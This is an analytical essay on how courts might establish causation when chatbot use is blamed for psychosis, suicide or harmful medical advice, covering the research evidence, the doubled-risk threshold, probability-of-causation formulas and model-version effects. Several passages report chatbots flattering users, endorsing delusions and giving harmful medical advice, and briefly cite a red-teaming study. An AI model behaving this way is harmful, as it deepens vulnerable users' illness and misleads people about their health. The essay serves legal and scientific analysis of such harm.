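A California judge who followed Kuhl would probably let an expert reason from a mixed body of studies, and would not dismiss a case just because the user had been ill before. Her separation of design from content should matter less for chatbots. Their responses come from the company's own software, not from other users, so Section 230 looks like a weaker defense. Companies could still raise a free-speech defense, as OpenAI has in the Raine case.

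The differences mostly favor the chatbot companies. Bagot could draw on many years of research, including studies that followed the same children over time. Every Instagram user gets much the same infinite scroll, whereas no two chatbot users read the same text. K.G.M. could also tell the jury how the apps had affected her, and Kuhl noted that jurors may award damages for emotional distress without expert testimony. A chatbot user who has died cannot testify, and one recovering from psychosis may be unsure whether the delusion or the chatbot use came first.

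### The evidence on chatbots

#### Psychosis and suicide

Published case reports show chatbots endorsing delusions, and some include the chat messages. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, concludes that this evidence can suggest a mechanism but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

OpenAI's usage figures are much larger, and easier to misread. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. *AI in Psychotherapy* applies these rates to about 900 million weekly users, which gives some 630,000 people in the first group and 1.35 million in the second. The figures don't show how many of these people were in trouble because they used ChatGPT, since there is no matching rate for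 similar people who did not use it.

Two hospital systems have searched their records for harm from chatbots. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (October 2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues reported that a chatbot appeared to have worsened psychosis in 28 (0.013%) of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. For 17 of the 28, it was a first episode. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

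Bergson and colleagues also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. About 16 would have if cases had been spread evenly over the study period. But far more people were using chatbots by then, doctors had begun to ask about them, and the records named ChatGPT in only 15 cases, so the timing is weak evidence that GPT-4o in particular was responsible. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation. They call it a cohort study, but they compared these patients with others whose notes mentioned AI, not with patients who never used a chatbot, so the study provides no relative risk for chatbot use.

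The other search covered nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them. Delusions got worse in 11 cases, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, and others involved suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. The researchers think many more cases exist, because staff record chatbot use only when they hear about it. They may be right, but staff are also more likely to record it when they already suspect harm.

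There is less evidence on suicide than on psychosis. The Danish review found some cases of worsened suicidal thinking, and researchers have tested how models respond to people in crisis, but neither kind of study measures whether chatbot users are more likely to die by suicide.

#### Dependence

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* screened 3,137 articles and included 119. It reports that people who use chatbots in a dependent way, with withdrawal symptoms, also tend to have more mental health symptoms, though either could be causing the other.

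A randomized trial did not resolve whether chatbots can cause this kind of injury. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial that assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT, such as text or voice, and personal or impersonal topics. The assignments made no significant difference to loneliness or dependence. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but because the amount of use was not assigned, this is no better evidence of causation than a survey finding. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it could not compare users with non-users.

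#### Medical advice

In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025), testers wrote realistic medical prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and judged roughly a sixth to a quarter of the responses inappropriate, depending on the model. Tests like this show what a patient might read, but they don't show what the patient would do after reading it.

A model can do much better on medical scenarios by itself than people do when they use it. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,298 people were given medical scenarios and randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, one of two other models, or any source they liked. The models alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using them named one less than 35% of the time, which was no better than the group who chose their own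 sources. Nobody in the study was really ill, so it did not measure injuries, but its results should make a court cautious about any expert who infers a model's effect on patients directly from its test scores.

#### Whether conversation can change behavior at all

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) provides evidence against an argument a company might make, that words from a machine do not move people to act. In the study, AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But giving money to charity is very different from suicide, and the study did not measure how often chatbots produce delusions.

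### Would an expert's opinion hold up?

The strongest general causation claim at present is that chatbots can worsen existing delusions. The table covers the nine Bradford Hill factors for that claim.

| Factor | Evidence as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Strength | Unknown, as neither hospital review yields a relative risk |
| Consistency | Reviews in two countries found similar cases |
| Specificity | Poor, because delusions have many causes |
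| Timing | Clear in a few cases with full logs, uncertain in most |
| Dose and response | Heavier users report more symptoms, but illness may drive the use |
| Plausibility | Good, because chatbots tend to agree with their users |
| Coherence | Mixed, because delusions have always taken up new technology, as they once did radio |
| Experiment | Chatbots can change beliefs and behavior, but no trial has tested delusions |
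| Analogy | Psychiatrists recognize delusions that one person passes to another |

Psychiatrists have begun to describe a possible mechanism. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that a chatbot's flattery and false statements interact with vulnerabilities the user already has. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* adds that the risk builds over days or weeks and rarely appears at a single tipping point. This fits a claim that a pattern of responses caused the injury better than a claim that one response did.

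A careful psychiatrist could probably testify to this in California under *Garner*. A federal judge might well exclude the same opinion because there is no controlled study. The claims that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people or cause suicide would be harder to defend in either court. The Vanderbilt review offers three cases for the psychosis claim.

### Where the comparison with chemicals breaks down

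A gram of sodium bromide is the same in every bottle, and toxicologists can relate grams to symptoms. The dose of a chatbot is harder to define. It could be hours of use, messages exchanged, or the number of times the chatbot endorsed a delusion. Two people who each spend 100 hours with ChatGPT, one on homework and the other on a conspiracy theory, have had the same dose only if dose is measured in hours.

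A study that measures hours of chatbot use can miss a real danger. Suppose that 1 in 100 heavy users has conversations that triple their risk of a breakdown, and the other 99 are unaffected. Heavy users as a group would have a relative risk of 1.02, which almost no study could detect. A company that cited such a study as proof of safety would be wrong about the users whose risk tripled.

The user also influences the dose. A user who is becoming paranoid types paranoid messages, and the chatbot responds to those, whereas a factory worker's illness does not change the solvent in the air. More illness leads to more dangerous text, which may lead to more illness. The finding that sicker people had worse conversations is therefore hard to interpret, even if a researcher can read every word.

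Exposure to a chatbot is easier to measure than exposure to a solvent, because chat logs record it exactly, while few workers know how much solvent they breathed in twenty years ago. If companies let researchers link logs to medical records, with patients' consent, a cohort study could count how often the chatbot endorsed a delusion, instead of hours of use, and check whether the endorsements came before the symptoms. Bergson and colleagues call for prospective studies that include chat logs.

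### When a study of one version is evidence about another

Unlike a drug, which keeps its formula for decades, a chatbot may change several times during a single study, and researchers often cannot tell which version they tested. In mid-2026, *Large language models for late-life depression* evaluated three consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 Instant, but could record only the model names shown on screen because the services did not reveal the exact versions.

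The differences between versions can be substantial. *Between Help and Harm*, which tested five models on messages from people in crisis, found gpt-5-nano markedly safer than the older gpt-4o-mini. But newer versions do not do better on every prompt. In the medical tests, GPT-3.5 did worst overall but responded appropriately to a significant number of prompts that the GPT-4 versions got wrong.

Kuhl faced a milder form of this problem. YouTube and Snap argued that their platforms differed from those in the studies, and she replied that she had no evidence of what features each platform had "at various times". She admitted the expert's testimony and left the companies to raise the differences at trial.

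The scientific question can be divided into how a vulnerable person reacts when a chatbot endorses a delusion and how often a model endorses delusions. The reaction depends mostly on the person and probably changes little from one model to the next. An expert can measure how often a particular version endorses delusions by re-running it. Similarly, regulators do not require the original trials to be repeated for a generic drug if the same active ingredient reaches the blood at about the same rate. For a chatbot, the active ingredient would be a behavior such as endorsing delusions.

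A study of patients who used GPT-4o could count as evidence about a later model if it identified the behavior that caused the harm, and if tests of both models found that behavior at similar rates. The tests should include long conversations with memory switched on, since a model that challenges a delusion in its first response may stop doing so by the hundredth. A study that reports only that "ChatGPT users" did worse is weak evidence about a later model, because nobody knows which behavior to test for.

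Even if the later model endorses delusions much less often, the study still helps a claimant establish general causation, which requires showing only that such responses can cause the injury. The lower rate makes it less likely that this user received such responses, but a complete log would show whether they did.

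## From group risk to an individual case: the probability of causation

Even if a study shows that a chatbot raises the risk of psychosis, some of its users would have become psychotic anyway, and the study cannot identify them. To apply a group result to one injured person, courts and epidemiologists estimate the probability of causation, which is the probability that an exposed person's injury would not have occurred, or would have occurred later, without the exposure.

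The usual estimate needs only simple arithmetic. Suppose that 100,000 people use a chatbot heavily for a year, and 150 of them have a psychotic breakdown. Among 100,000 comparable people who do not use it, 100 do. The relative risk (RR) is 1.5, and 50 of the 150 cases are in excess of the number expected. Anyone who picks one of the 150 at random has a 50 in 150 chance, or one third, of picking an excess case. For any relative risk above 1, the same reasoning gives

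probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

A relative risk of 1.2 gives 17%, 2 gives 50%, 4 gives 75% and 10 gives 90%.

### How a doubled risk became a legal threshold

A civil claimant has to show that causation is more likely than not, and the formula gives a probability above 50% when the relative risk is above 2. Schachtman Law's *Contra Parascandola's Reduction of Specific Causation to Risk*, a blog post defending this threshold, traces the argument to Victor Bond, a physician who suggested it in 1959.

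Judge Schwarzer's opinion in *Cook v. United States* (1982) concerned the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign, which the US government stopped after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disorder. In the third week after vaccination, the rate was nearly 3.5 cases per million people per week, compared with 0.22 among the unvaccinated. This gives a relative risk of about 16 and a probability of causation of about 94%. Over the first six weeks, the relative risk of severe cases was 4.0 to 7.8, according to NEJM Clinician, which gives a probability of causation of 75% to 87%. The government accepted liability for illnesses that began within ten weeks of vaccination because, by its figures, the rate fell below twice the normal rate shortly before then.

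The three plaintiffs in *Cook* fell ill about 13 weeks after their shots. One of their experts adjusted the data for unreported cases and estimated a rate of 0.79 per million in weeks 13 to 18. He divided this by a background rate of 0.24 to get a relative risk of 3.3, which gives a probability of causation of about 70%. But estimates of the background rate ranged from 0.19 to 0.44. At 0.44, the relative risk is 1.8 and the probability is 44%. Schwarzer saw no good reason to choose one estimate over the others, so he required the plaintiffs to show a rate more than double the highest one, and they lost. He also considered the adjustment for unreported cases speculative. Anyone who applies the formula to chatbots will also need a background rate, and the published studies of chatbot harm do not provide one.

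The most influential ruling is Judge Kozinski's 1995 opinion in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*, written after the Supreme Court sent the Bendectin case back to a federal appeals court. Kozinski applied California tort law, under which the plaintiffs had to show that the drug had probably caused their own limb defects. About one baby in 1,000 is born with such a defect, so they needed evidence of a rate above two in 1,000 among babies whose mothers took the drug. None of their experts claimed a rate that high. Kozinski went further and wrote that a relative risk below two "actually tends to disprove legal causation".

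A federal court's reading of California law does not bind state courts, but the California appeals court adopted that reading in *Cooper*, a case about the diabetes drug Actos. According to Schachtman Law, the expert in *Cooper* relied on studies with relative risks of bladder cancer between 2.54 and 6.97, which correspond to probabilities of causation of 61% and 86%. The San Francisco claimants should therefore expect the threshold to come up if they use statistics to prove specific causation. They may be able to avoid it with other evidence, such as the expert opinion and history of use that allowed K.G.M.'s social media case to reach a jury.

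Texas has the strictest version of the doubled-risk requirement. In *Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals v. Havner* (1997), another Bendectin case, a majority of the Texas Supreme Court found the evidence legally insufficient. Mondaq's *Texas Supreme Court imposes strict standards governing use of epidemiological evidence* explains that *Havner* requires statistically significant studies showing a doubled risk at a dose and duration comparable to the plaintiff's. The court added that a relative risk above 2 is not a "litmus test", because even a strong association may not be causal. In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Felicia Garza, et al* (2011), the court applied *Havner*'s requirements to the painkiller Vioxx and overturned a jury's entire award of $7 million in compensation to the family of a man who died.

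Under the threshold, a small difference in relative risk can determine whether all the injured people recover damages or none do. With a relative risk of 1.9, there are 190 cases for every 100 expected, and nobody recovers damages even though the product caused at least 90 of the injuries. With a relative risk of 2.1, there are 210 cases, and everyone recovers damages, although up to 100 of them would have been injured anyway. Kozinski conceded that the rule would produce unjust results, but thought some unfairness inevitable when courts have to rely on probabilities. Some scholars would avoid this all-or-nothing result by making damages proportional to the probability of causation.

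### Courts that reject the threshold or ask for more

Tortini's *Matrixx Unloaded* (2011) lists dozens of American decisions on the doubled-risk threshold. Many apply it, but some treat a doubled risk as relevant but not required. According to Goldberg, the American Law Institute's reporters, whose summaries of tort law many judges follow, called a fixed threshold "usually inappropriate". They noted that a smaller increase can be enough if the claimant rules out other known causes.

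Suppose that illegal drugs explain 60 of the 100 expected cases among the 150 breakdowns, and a blood test shows that one user had taken none. That user belongs to the remaining 90 cases, of which 50 are excess, so the probability of causation rises from 33% to 56%, although the relative risk in the study is still 1.5. This assumes that the chatbot's excess cases occurred in people who had not taken drugs. Kozinski accepted this kind of reasoning in a footnote about a plaintiff who smokes but does not drink. He upheld the exclusion of the Bendectin experts partly because they had not attempted such reasoning.

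British judges have been more cautious about statistics. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Ltd; Knowsley Metropolitan Borough Council v Willmore* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that workers with mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, did not have to show a doubled risk. Goldberg recounts that the judges disagreed about using the doubled-risk test for other diseases. Lord Phillips would have allowed it where a person was exposed to two possible causes one after the other, but not where the causes acted together. A chatbot that reinforces an existing delusion acts together with the illness, so even he would probably not have used the test in such a case. Lord Rodger and Lady Hale rejected the doubled-risk test as a test of causation. Lord Kerr warned that epidemiological evidence can carry "a false air of authority".

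Lord Rodger wanted some non-statistical evidence about the individual as well, such as proof that a patient fell ill immediately after taking a drug. A chat log could provide such evidence. If a delusion about a particular neighbor first appears in the chatbot's response and the user repeats it the next day, that sequence is more informative about this user than a relative risk is.

An Australian appeal shows how courts can go wrong when the claimant was already at risk. The trial judge found that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of a heart attack and had contributed to Mr. Peterson's. The appeal court reversed the decision, partly because his age, weight, blood pressure and smoking history already gave him a 25% chance of a heart attack within five years. Goldberg argues that this existing risk does not support the court's conclusion. If the drug raises a healthy person's risk from 1% to 2.01%,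 and a sick person's from 10% to 20.01%, the probability of causation is just over 50% for both. Chatbot companies will often point to a user's earlier illness. That illness lowers the probability of causation only if the chatbot raises the risk by a smaller factor in people who are already ill, and for delusions the factor may well be larger.

### Injuries that exposure hastens

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins raised the most serious objection to the formula in papers from 1988 onward. The formula counts only excess cases, but an exposure can also bring forward cases that would have happened anyway. In *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, Höfler (2005) explains that courts treat an exposure as a cause if the injury would otherwise have happened later. If the chatbot brought forward 40 of the 100 expected breakdowns and added 50 more, it was a cause of 90 of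 the 150 cases, or 60%. The relative risk would still be 1.5, and the formula would still give 33%.

Researchers cannot solve this by recording when each person falls ill, as a small invented cohort shows. Ten people use a chatbot, and three of them have breakdowns, in years 1, 2 and 3. Ten perfectly matched people do not use it, and three of them have breakdowns, in years 2, 3 and 4. Everyone else stays well. At least two accounts of how the chatbot affected each user fit these facts.

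| User | Breakdown without the chatbot | Breakdown with it, if it affected everyone | Breakdown with it, if it affected only Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Year 2 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| Ben | Year 3 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
| Cara | Year 4 | Year 3 | Year 1 |

Researchers would see the same dates in both histories, but the probability of causation differs. It is 100% if the chatbot hastened all three breakdowns, and 33% for a randomly chosen case if it hastened only Cara's.

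The formula's result also depends on when the study ends. After two years, there have been two breakdowns among users and one among non-users, so the formula gives 50%. After three years it gives 33%, and after four years 0%, because by then both groups have had three breakdowns. The problem is worst for deaths, because everyone dies eventually and a long enough study would show a relative risk of 1 for any poison. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* (Morfeld, 2004) uses matched twins to show that even statistical models built to analyze timing can miss part of this effect.

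These examples assume that it is already fixed whether each person would fall ill with or without the exposure. In *The probability of causation under a stochastic model for individual risk* (1989), Robins and Greenland instead give each person a probability of falling ill at any moment, which the exposure can raise. The formula can still be wrong under this model. Suppose half of a group of 1,000 users are vulnerable, with a 20% chance of a breakdown each year without the chatbot and 40% with it, while the other half have no risk. In the first year, 200 users have breakdowns, compared with 100 in an equal group of non-users, and the formula correctly gives 50%. In the second year, 120 of the remaining 800 users have breakdowns, compared with 80 of the remaining 900 non-users. The relative risk falls to about 1.7 and the formula gives 41%, although the correct figure is still 50% because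 the chatbot still doubles each vulnerable user's risk.

The chatbot still doubles every vulnerable person's risk in the second year. The formula's answer falls because more of the vulnerable users have already fallen ill, which leaves the remaining users less vulnerable, on average, than the remaining non-users. Researchers cannot correct for this unless they can tell who is vulnerable. Even the average probability of causation is therefore not identifiable, which means that epidemiological data can set limits on it but cannot determine it, no matter how much data researchers collect.

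For this reason, Broadbent (2015), in *Epidemiological evidence in law*, treats the formula's result as a minimum. He criticizes a South Korean ruling that epidemiology could not prove what caused an individual smoker's lung cancer. He argues that if smokers get lung cancer 20 times as often as non-smokers, the probability that smoking caused a typical smoker's cancer is at least 95%. By the same logic, a relative risk below 2 does not by itself show that causation is improbable.

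#### The reply from defenders of the threshold

Schachtman Law answers that hastening, where an exposure brings illness forward, is speculation without evidence of it. Researchers can look for hastening by plotting how many people in each group are still well over time. Another Schachtman Law post argues that if an exposure affects some people more than others, researchers can study the subgroup that resembles the plaintiff, and the plaintiff then needs a relative risk above 2 in that subgroup. Because the plaintiff has the burden of proof, a more complicated theory of causation gives the plaintiff more to prove.

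The reply is right about the burden of proof. A claimant whose only evidence is a relative risk of 1.5 has shown that the probability of causation is between 33% and 100%, which gives jurors no basis for choosing a figure above 50%. But the reply underestimates how hard it is to test for hastening. In the cohort above, researchers know every date and still cannot tell whether the chatbot affected one person or three. The burden of proof also doesn't support the stronger claim in the 1995 *Daubert* opinion. A company that cites a relative risk of 1.5 has shown that the study does not prove the claimant's case, but not that its product was probably harmless to that claimant. If there is other evidence, such as a detailed chat log, jurors should not treat the low relative risk as evidence against causation.

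### What a perfect trial would leave open

Philip Dawid, David Faigman and Stephen Fienberg, in *Fitting Science into Legal Contexts* (2014), distinguish the effects of causes from the causes of effects. Someone deciding whether to use a chatbot can use a randomized trial to learn its effects, such as how much it would raise the risk of a breakdown. A court has to decide whether the chatbot caused a breakdown that has already happened. Even a perfect trial usually cannot settle that, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the chatbot.

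In *Probabilities of causation* (2000), the computer scientists Jin Tian and Judea Pearl worked out what such data can establish. Their "probability of necessity" is the probability that a person who was exposed and injured would have escaped the injury without the exposure. It concerns whether the injury occurs within a set period, and so leaves out injuries that exposure merely hastened within that period. Let *p*₁ be the risk among exposed people and *p*₀ the risk among unexposed people. If the groups are comparable, then

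(*p*₁ − *p*₀) ÷ *p*₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ (1 − *p*₀) ÷ *p*₁

with the lower limit replaced by 0 if it is negative, and the upper limit by 1 if it is greater than 1. The lower limit is the usual formula in different notation.

The upper limit is below 100% only when injuries are common. If 90% of exposed people and 60% of unexposed people are injured, the probability of causation lies between 33% and 44%. If the rates are 0.15% and 0.1%, as in the example of 150 breakdowns, the relative risk is the same but the probability lies between 33% and 100%. Psychosis and suicide are rare enough that the upper limit will almost always be 100%.

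The formula gives the exact probability of causation if one more assumption holds, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity: the exposure never prevents an injury. This is reasonable for asbestos but doubtful for chatbots, since a chatbot might talk one user out of suicide and encourage another. Suppose that 100 users would have attempted suicide without the chatbot. It dissuades 40 of them but causes 90 others to make an attempt, so there are 150 attempts. The chatbot caused 90 of the 150, or 60%, while the formula gives 33%. For a given relative risk, the more injuries a product prevents, the more it must have caused, so a company that proves its product saves lives would make the formula less reliable as a defense.

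### Compensation for radiation

Some governments use the probability of causation to decide compensation for workers who develop cancer after exposure to radiation. The calculation starts with data on survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan. It adjusts for the type of cancer, the worker's sex, the radiation dose, the ages at exposure and diagnosis, and, for lung cancer, smoking (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018, *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation*). It then applies the usual formula for the probability of causation.

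The US program for nuclear weapons workers compensates a worker if the upper credibility limit for the probability of causation is at least 50%, even if the best estimate is lower. To find this limit, its software repeats the calculation thousands of times with different plausible values for the dose and the risk, and takes the figure that 99% of the results fall below. Uncertainty therefore counts in the worker's favor, whereas in court it usually counts against the claimant. By September 2015 the program had compensated 10,479 of 37,155 claims, or 28%, according to Kim and colleagues. A British scheme had paid 156 of 1,496, about 10%.

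South Korea uses a similar calculation as evidence, though the law does not require it. Sixteen claims between 2005 and 2015 used it, and five succeeded. In one of the five, a worker with leukemia had a probability of causation of 48% at the 95th percentile and 53.8% at the 99th. The best estimate must have been lower than both, so a court that looked only at that estimate would have rejected his claim.

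Two other successful claimants had probabilities of causation far below 50%, even at the 99th percentile. One, a radiologist with leukemia, had a figure of 9.1%. The officials did not believe his recorded dose, because his co-workers had higher ones and testified that they used to work without the badges that measure radiation. The other, who installed X-ray equipment and had lymphoma, had a figure of 15.7% and succeeded for a similar reason. Kim and colleagues conclude that an accurate dose matters more than the calculation.

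They also report that the American scientists who revised the method accepted that Greenland's objection might have theoretical merit, but found it unpersuasive in practice given what is known about radiation. That position is defensible for a compensation scheme, which has to treat thousands of claims consistently and can deliberately err in the workers' favor.

Such a scheme would be hard to run for chatbots now. Chat logs could establish the dose, but researchers have nothing like the data on bomb survivors to convert that dose into risk. If they know almost nothing about the size of the risk, the upper credibility limit will be close to 100% for nearly everyone, and a scheme with the American rule would pay almost every user who became ill. The scheme could work only after cohort studies had narrowed the range of risk estimates.

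### When the group used different versions

A study of ChatGPT users may combine people who used different model versions. Suppose that 20% of users used a version that quadruples the risk of a breakdown, and 80% used one that does not affect the risk.

| | Users | Expected cases | Actual cases | Relative risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful version | 20,000 | 20 | 80 | 4 | 75% |
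| Harmless version | 80,000 | 80 | 80 | 1 | 0% |
| Both together | 100,000 | 100 | 160 | 1.6 | 37.5% |

A court that applied the threshold to the combined figure would reject all 160 claims, including 80 in which causation is 75% likely. Combining versions can also disadvantage the company. If half of the users had the harmful version, the overall relative risk would be 2.5 and the formula would give 60%, so people injured while using the harmless version could also win.

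The combined figure is still right for an injured person who doesn't know which version they used. Half of the 160 injured people used the harmful version, so there is a 50% chance that this person did, and 50% of 75% is 37.5%. Evidence about the version changes the figure. If it is 90% likely that the person used the harmful version, the probability of causation is 0.9 × 75%, or about 68%. The probability passes 50% once the harmful version is more than two-thirds likely. A version identifier in the log, or even a reliable date, could therefore decide the case. A date might not be enough for someone injured during the five days in April 2025 when OpenAI was rolling out and withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, so they might have to argue about these percentages.

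Existing law offers some support for separating the versions. *Cook* separated vaccinated people by the number of weeks since their shots, and *Havner* calls for studies of people with a comparable dose. *Causality and Association* (Mengersen, Moynihan and Tweedie, 2007) argues that causation in the population must be established at the plaintiff's level of exposure. The same reasoning applies to what users read. In the earlier example where 1 in 100 heavy users had conversations that tripled their risk, the formula gives a probability of causation of 2% for heavy users as a whole, but 67% for someone whose log contains such a conversation.

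But dividing the data leaves fewer cases in each group. By one count, only nine of the vaccinated patients in the *Cook* data fell ill 12 weeks or more after their shots, so a few misdiagnoses could change the result. Lawyers may also be tempted to divide the data many ways and pick the group that looks worst. If researchers test 20 harmless versions separately at the usual 0.05 level of significance, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to affect the risk. An expert should choose the divisions before seeing the results, using evidence about how the versions behaved, such as how often each endorsed delusions in a re-run.

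### Distressed people who seek out chatbots

Every figure so far assumes that exposed and unexposed people would have had the same risk without the chatbot, which is false if people turn to chatbots because they are already becoming ill. If a study finds that heavy users have four times the normal risk, but they would have had three times the normal risk without the chatbot, then the chatbot multiplied their risk by only 4 ÷ 3. The formula should therefore use 4 ÷ 3, which gives 25%, instead of 4, which gives 75%. In the earlier example of a million people, the formula would give 88% even though the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

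Tian and Pearl provide a lower limit that holds even when users differ from non-users in this way. It requires an estimate, ideally from a randomized trial, of how many people would be injured if nobody were exposed. Then

probability of necessity ≥ (actual injury rate − injury rate if nobody were exposed) ÷ share of the population both exposed and injured

In the example of a million people, 1% were hospitalized, and half of those hospitalized were heavy users. If a trial showed that the rate would still be 1% without heavy use, the lower limit would be zero. If the rate would fall to 0.8%, the lower limit would be 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40%. Researchers could ethically run such a trial by asking randomly chosen people to stay off chatbots, but they would need about 35,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.8%.

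It may be easier to compare users of one version with users of another. When a company switches everyone to a new version on the same day, distressed users and well users get it at the same time, so a later rise in breakdowns is harder to attribute to who chose to use the chatbot. This comparison shows how much more dangerous one version is than the other, but not how dangerous either is compared with no chatbot. It also works only when users did not choose the version themselves. The few people who still chose GPT-4o in early 2026, for example, may have differed from other users in many ways.

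## Separating the developer's fault from the luck of the draw

Suppose a man uses a chat log to prove that a chatbot told him he could safely take two painkillers together, and medical evidence to prove that the combination damaged his liver. He has shown that the response injured him, but to win a negligence claim he must also show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. This is harder because a carefully developed chatbot might have given him the same bad advice.

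### Removing only the fault

The same problem comes up in road accidents. A driver doing 35 miles an hour in a 30 zone hits a child who runs into the road. The driving caused the injury, but the speeding caused it only if a car doing 30 would have stopped in time or done less harm. Tortious-aspect causation is the requirement that the injury come from the aspect of the conduct that made it unreasonably risky.

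An engineer can calculate a stopping distance, but in a chatbot case the model a careful developer would have released usually does not exist. The claimant therefore has to show what proper testing would have found, what the developer would have done about it, and what the resulting model would have written to this user. Suppose the chatbot gives the bad advice in 3% of conversations like the man's. A developer who tried 100 such conversations before release would have had a 95% chance of seeing the bad advice at least once. If there is an 80% chance that the developer would then have fixed the problem, there is a 76% chance that the man would have used a fixed model. He still has to show that the fixed model would have answered him safely.

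The 95% also holds only if the developer would have tested for the right problem. None of OpenAI's tests of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o measured flattery.

A model's inner workings seldom help to separate fault from chance. Hilbert (2026) argues in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that courts can trace an AI system's output to design decisions by identifiable people, but lists proving fault inside an opaque model among four remaining gaps. The law professor Gabriel Weil treats this difficulty as a reason for strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts judge human error without understanding neuroscience, and can judge a developer by its policies, release decisions and overall accident rates. That reply addresses carelessness well, but an overall accident rate does not show that a careful developer's model would not have injured this user.

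### Which alternative to imagine

A causal claim always compares what happened with what would have happened under some alternative. In Höfler's example of drug trials, the measured effect of a new drug depends on whether it is compared with a placebo or with an existing drug. In a lawsuit, the alleged fault determines the comparison. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), which Ramakrishnan quotes, Pennsylvania's highest court described a drug company's duties as a continuum that runs from warning patients, through warning them more strongly, to keeping the drug off the market. Each duty implies a different counterfactual, and the same is true of a chatbot developer's duties.

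| What the claimant alleges | Counterfactual | Does the counterfactual involve a new random draw? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer should not have released the chatbot | No chatbot | No, but the person might have found the same advice elsewhere |
| The design was defective, or the testing was careless | A safer version in the same conversation | Yes |
| The developer failed to warn users | The same chatbot with a warning | No, if the warning appears outside the conversation, but the person might have ignored it |
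| The developer failed to stop dangerous conversations | A conversation that ends before the disputed response | No |
| No fault | Another draw from the same model | Yes, but nothing about the developer's conduct changes |

Bad information would still be available if the chatbot had never been released. The man who poisoned himself with bromide might have found the same chemistry through a search engine. A claimant who argues that the injury would not have happened without the chatbot must also persuade a court that releasing it at all was careless, which is a bolder claim than saying that it lacked a particular safeguard.

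Claimants have some choice about which fault to allege, and a reason to prefer one that doesn't require working out what another randomly generated response would have said. If OpenAI should have ended a conversation at 11 p.m., nobody needs to ask what a better model would have written at midnight. Claimants still have to show that the later messages mattered and that the user would not have just opened a new chat.

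### "It would probably not say that again"

A developer has no defense on causation merely because its model would probably not repeat a harmful response. Drivers who run red lights usually don't hit anyone, but that doesn't excuse a driver who does. If it were a defense, no rare harm would ever have a cause, however many people suffered it. A model that responds harmfully 3% of the time would give 300,000 harmful responses in 10 million similar conversations. The low rate is still relevant to whether the model gave the response at all, if there is no log, and it can be relevant to whether the developer was careless, since the developer may have done everything reasonable to make the response rare.

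Companies do not do much better by arguing that they could not have made the response rarer, because a court can treat releasing a model with that risk as the careless act. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer who made this argument about egregiously dangerous behavior would risk punitive damages.

The claimant cannot rely on the odds either. Another response drawn from the same model would have been safe 97% of the time, but that would also be true if the developer had been careful and the model still had a 3% error rate. Drawing again removes the claimant's bad luck but not any fault on the developer's part.

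### A 3% model and a 2% model

Now suppose the experts agree that careful development would have reduced the model's rate of giving the harmful response from 3% to 2%. The man received the harmful response from the actual model. How likely is it that the safer model would have answered him safely?

If the safer model's answer is an independent draw, the probability that it would have spared the man is 98%, because it errs only 2% of the time whatever the actual model did. If instead both models use the same random numbers, and the safer one errs only where the actual one does, two-thirds of the people who got the harmful response would have got it from the safer model too, so the probability is only 33%. The table shows what would happen to 10,000 users.

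| How the draws pair up | Harmful from both models | Harmful from the actual model only | Harmful from the safer model only | Chance that the safer model would have spared an injured user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same random numbers | 200 | 100 | 0 | 33% |
| Independent draws | 6 | 294 | 194 | 98% |
| Never both harmful | 0 | 300 | 200 | 100% |

In every row the actual model gives 300 harmful responses and the safer one gives 200. Re-runs measure only those two totals. However many times an expert runs each model, the results can't show which row is right, because nobody can run both models on the same past occasion. But the man loses with the first row and may win with the others. If we include the 76% chance that the developer would have found and fixed the problem, the probability that the developer's fault caused his injury is about 25% in the first row and 75% in the second.

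In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) begin with the same question about a patient who dies in the hospital, and explain why data cannot answer it. The software might draw a number between 0 and 100 for each user, with the actual model giving the harmful response when the number is below 3. One program could make the safer model give that response when the number is below 2, which produces the first row. Another could make the safer model give it when the number is above 98, which produces the last row. Under both programs, the safer model gives the harmful response 2% of the time.

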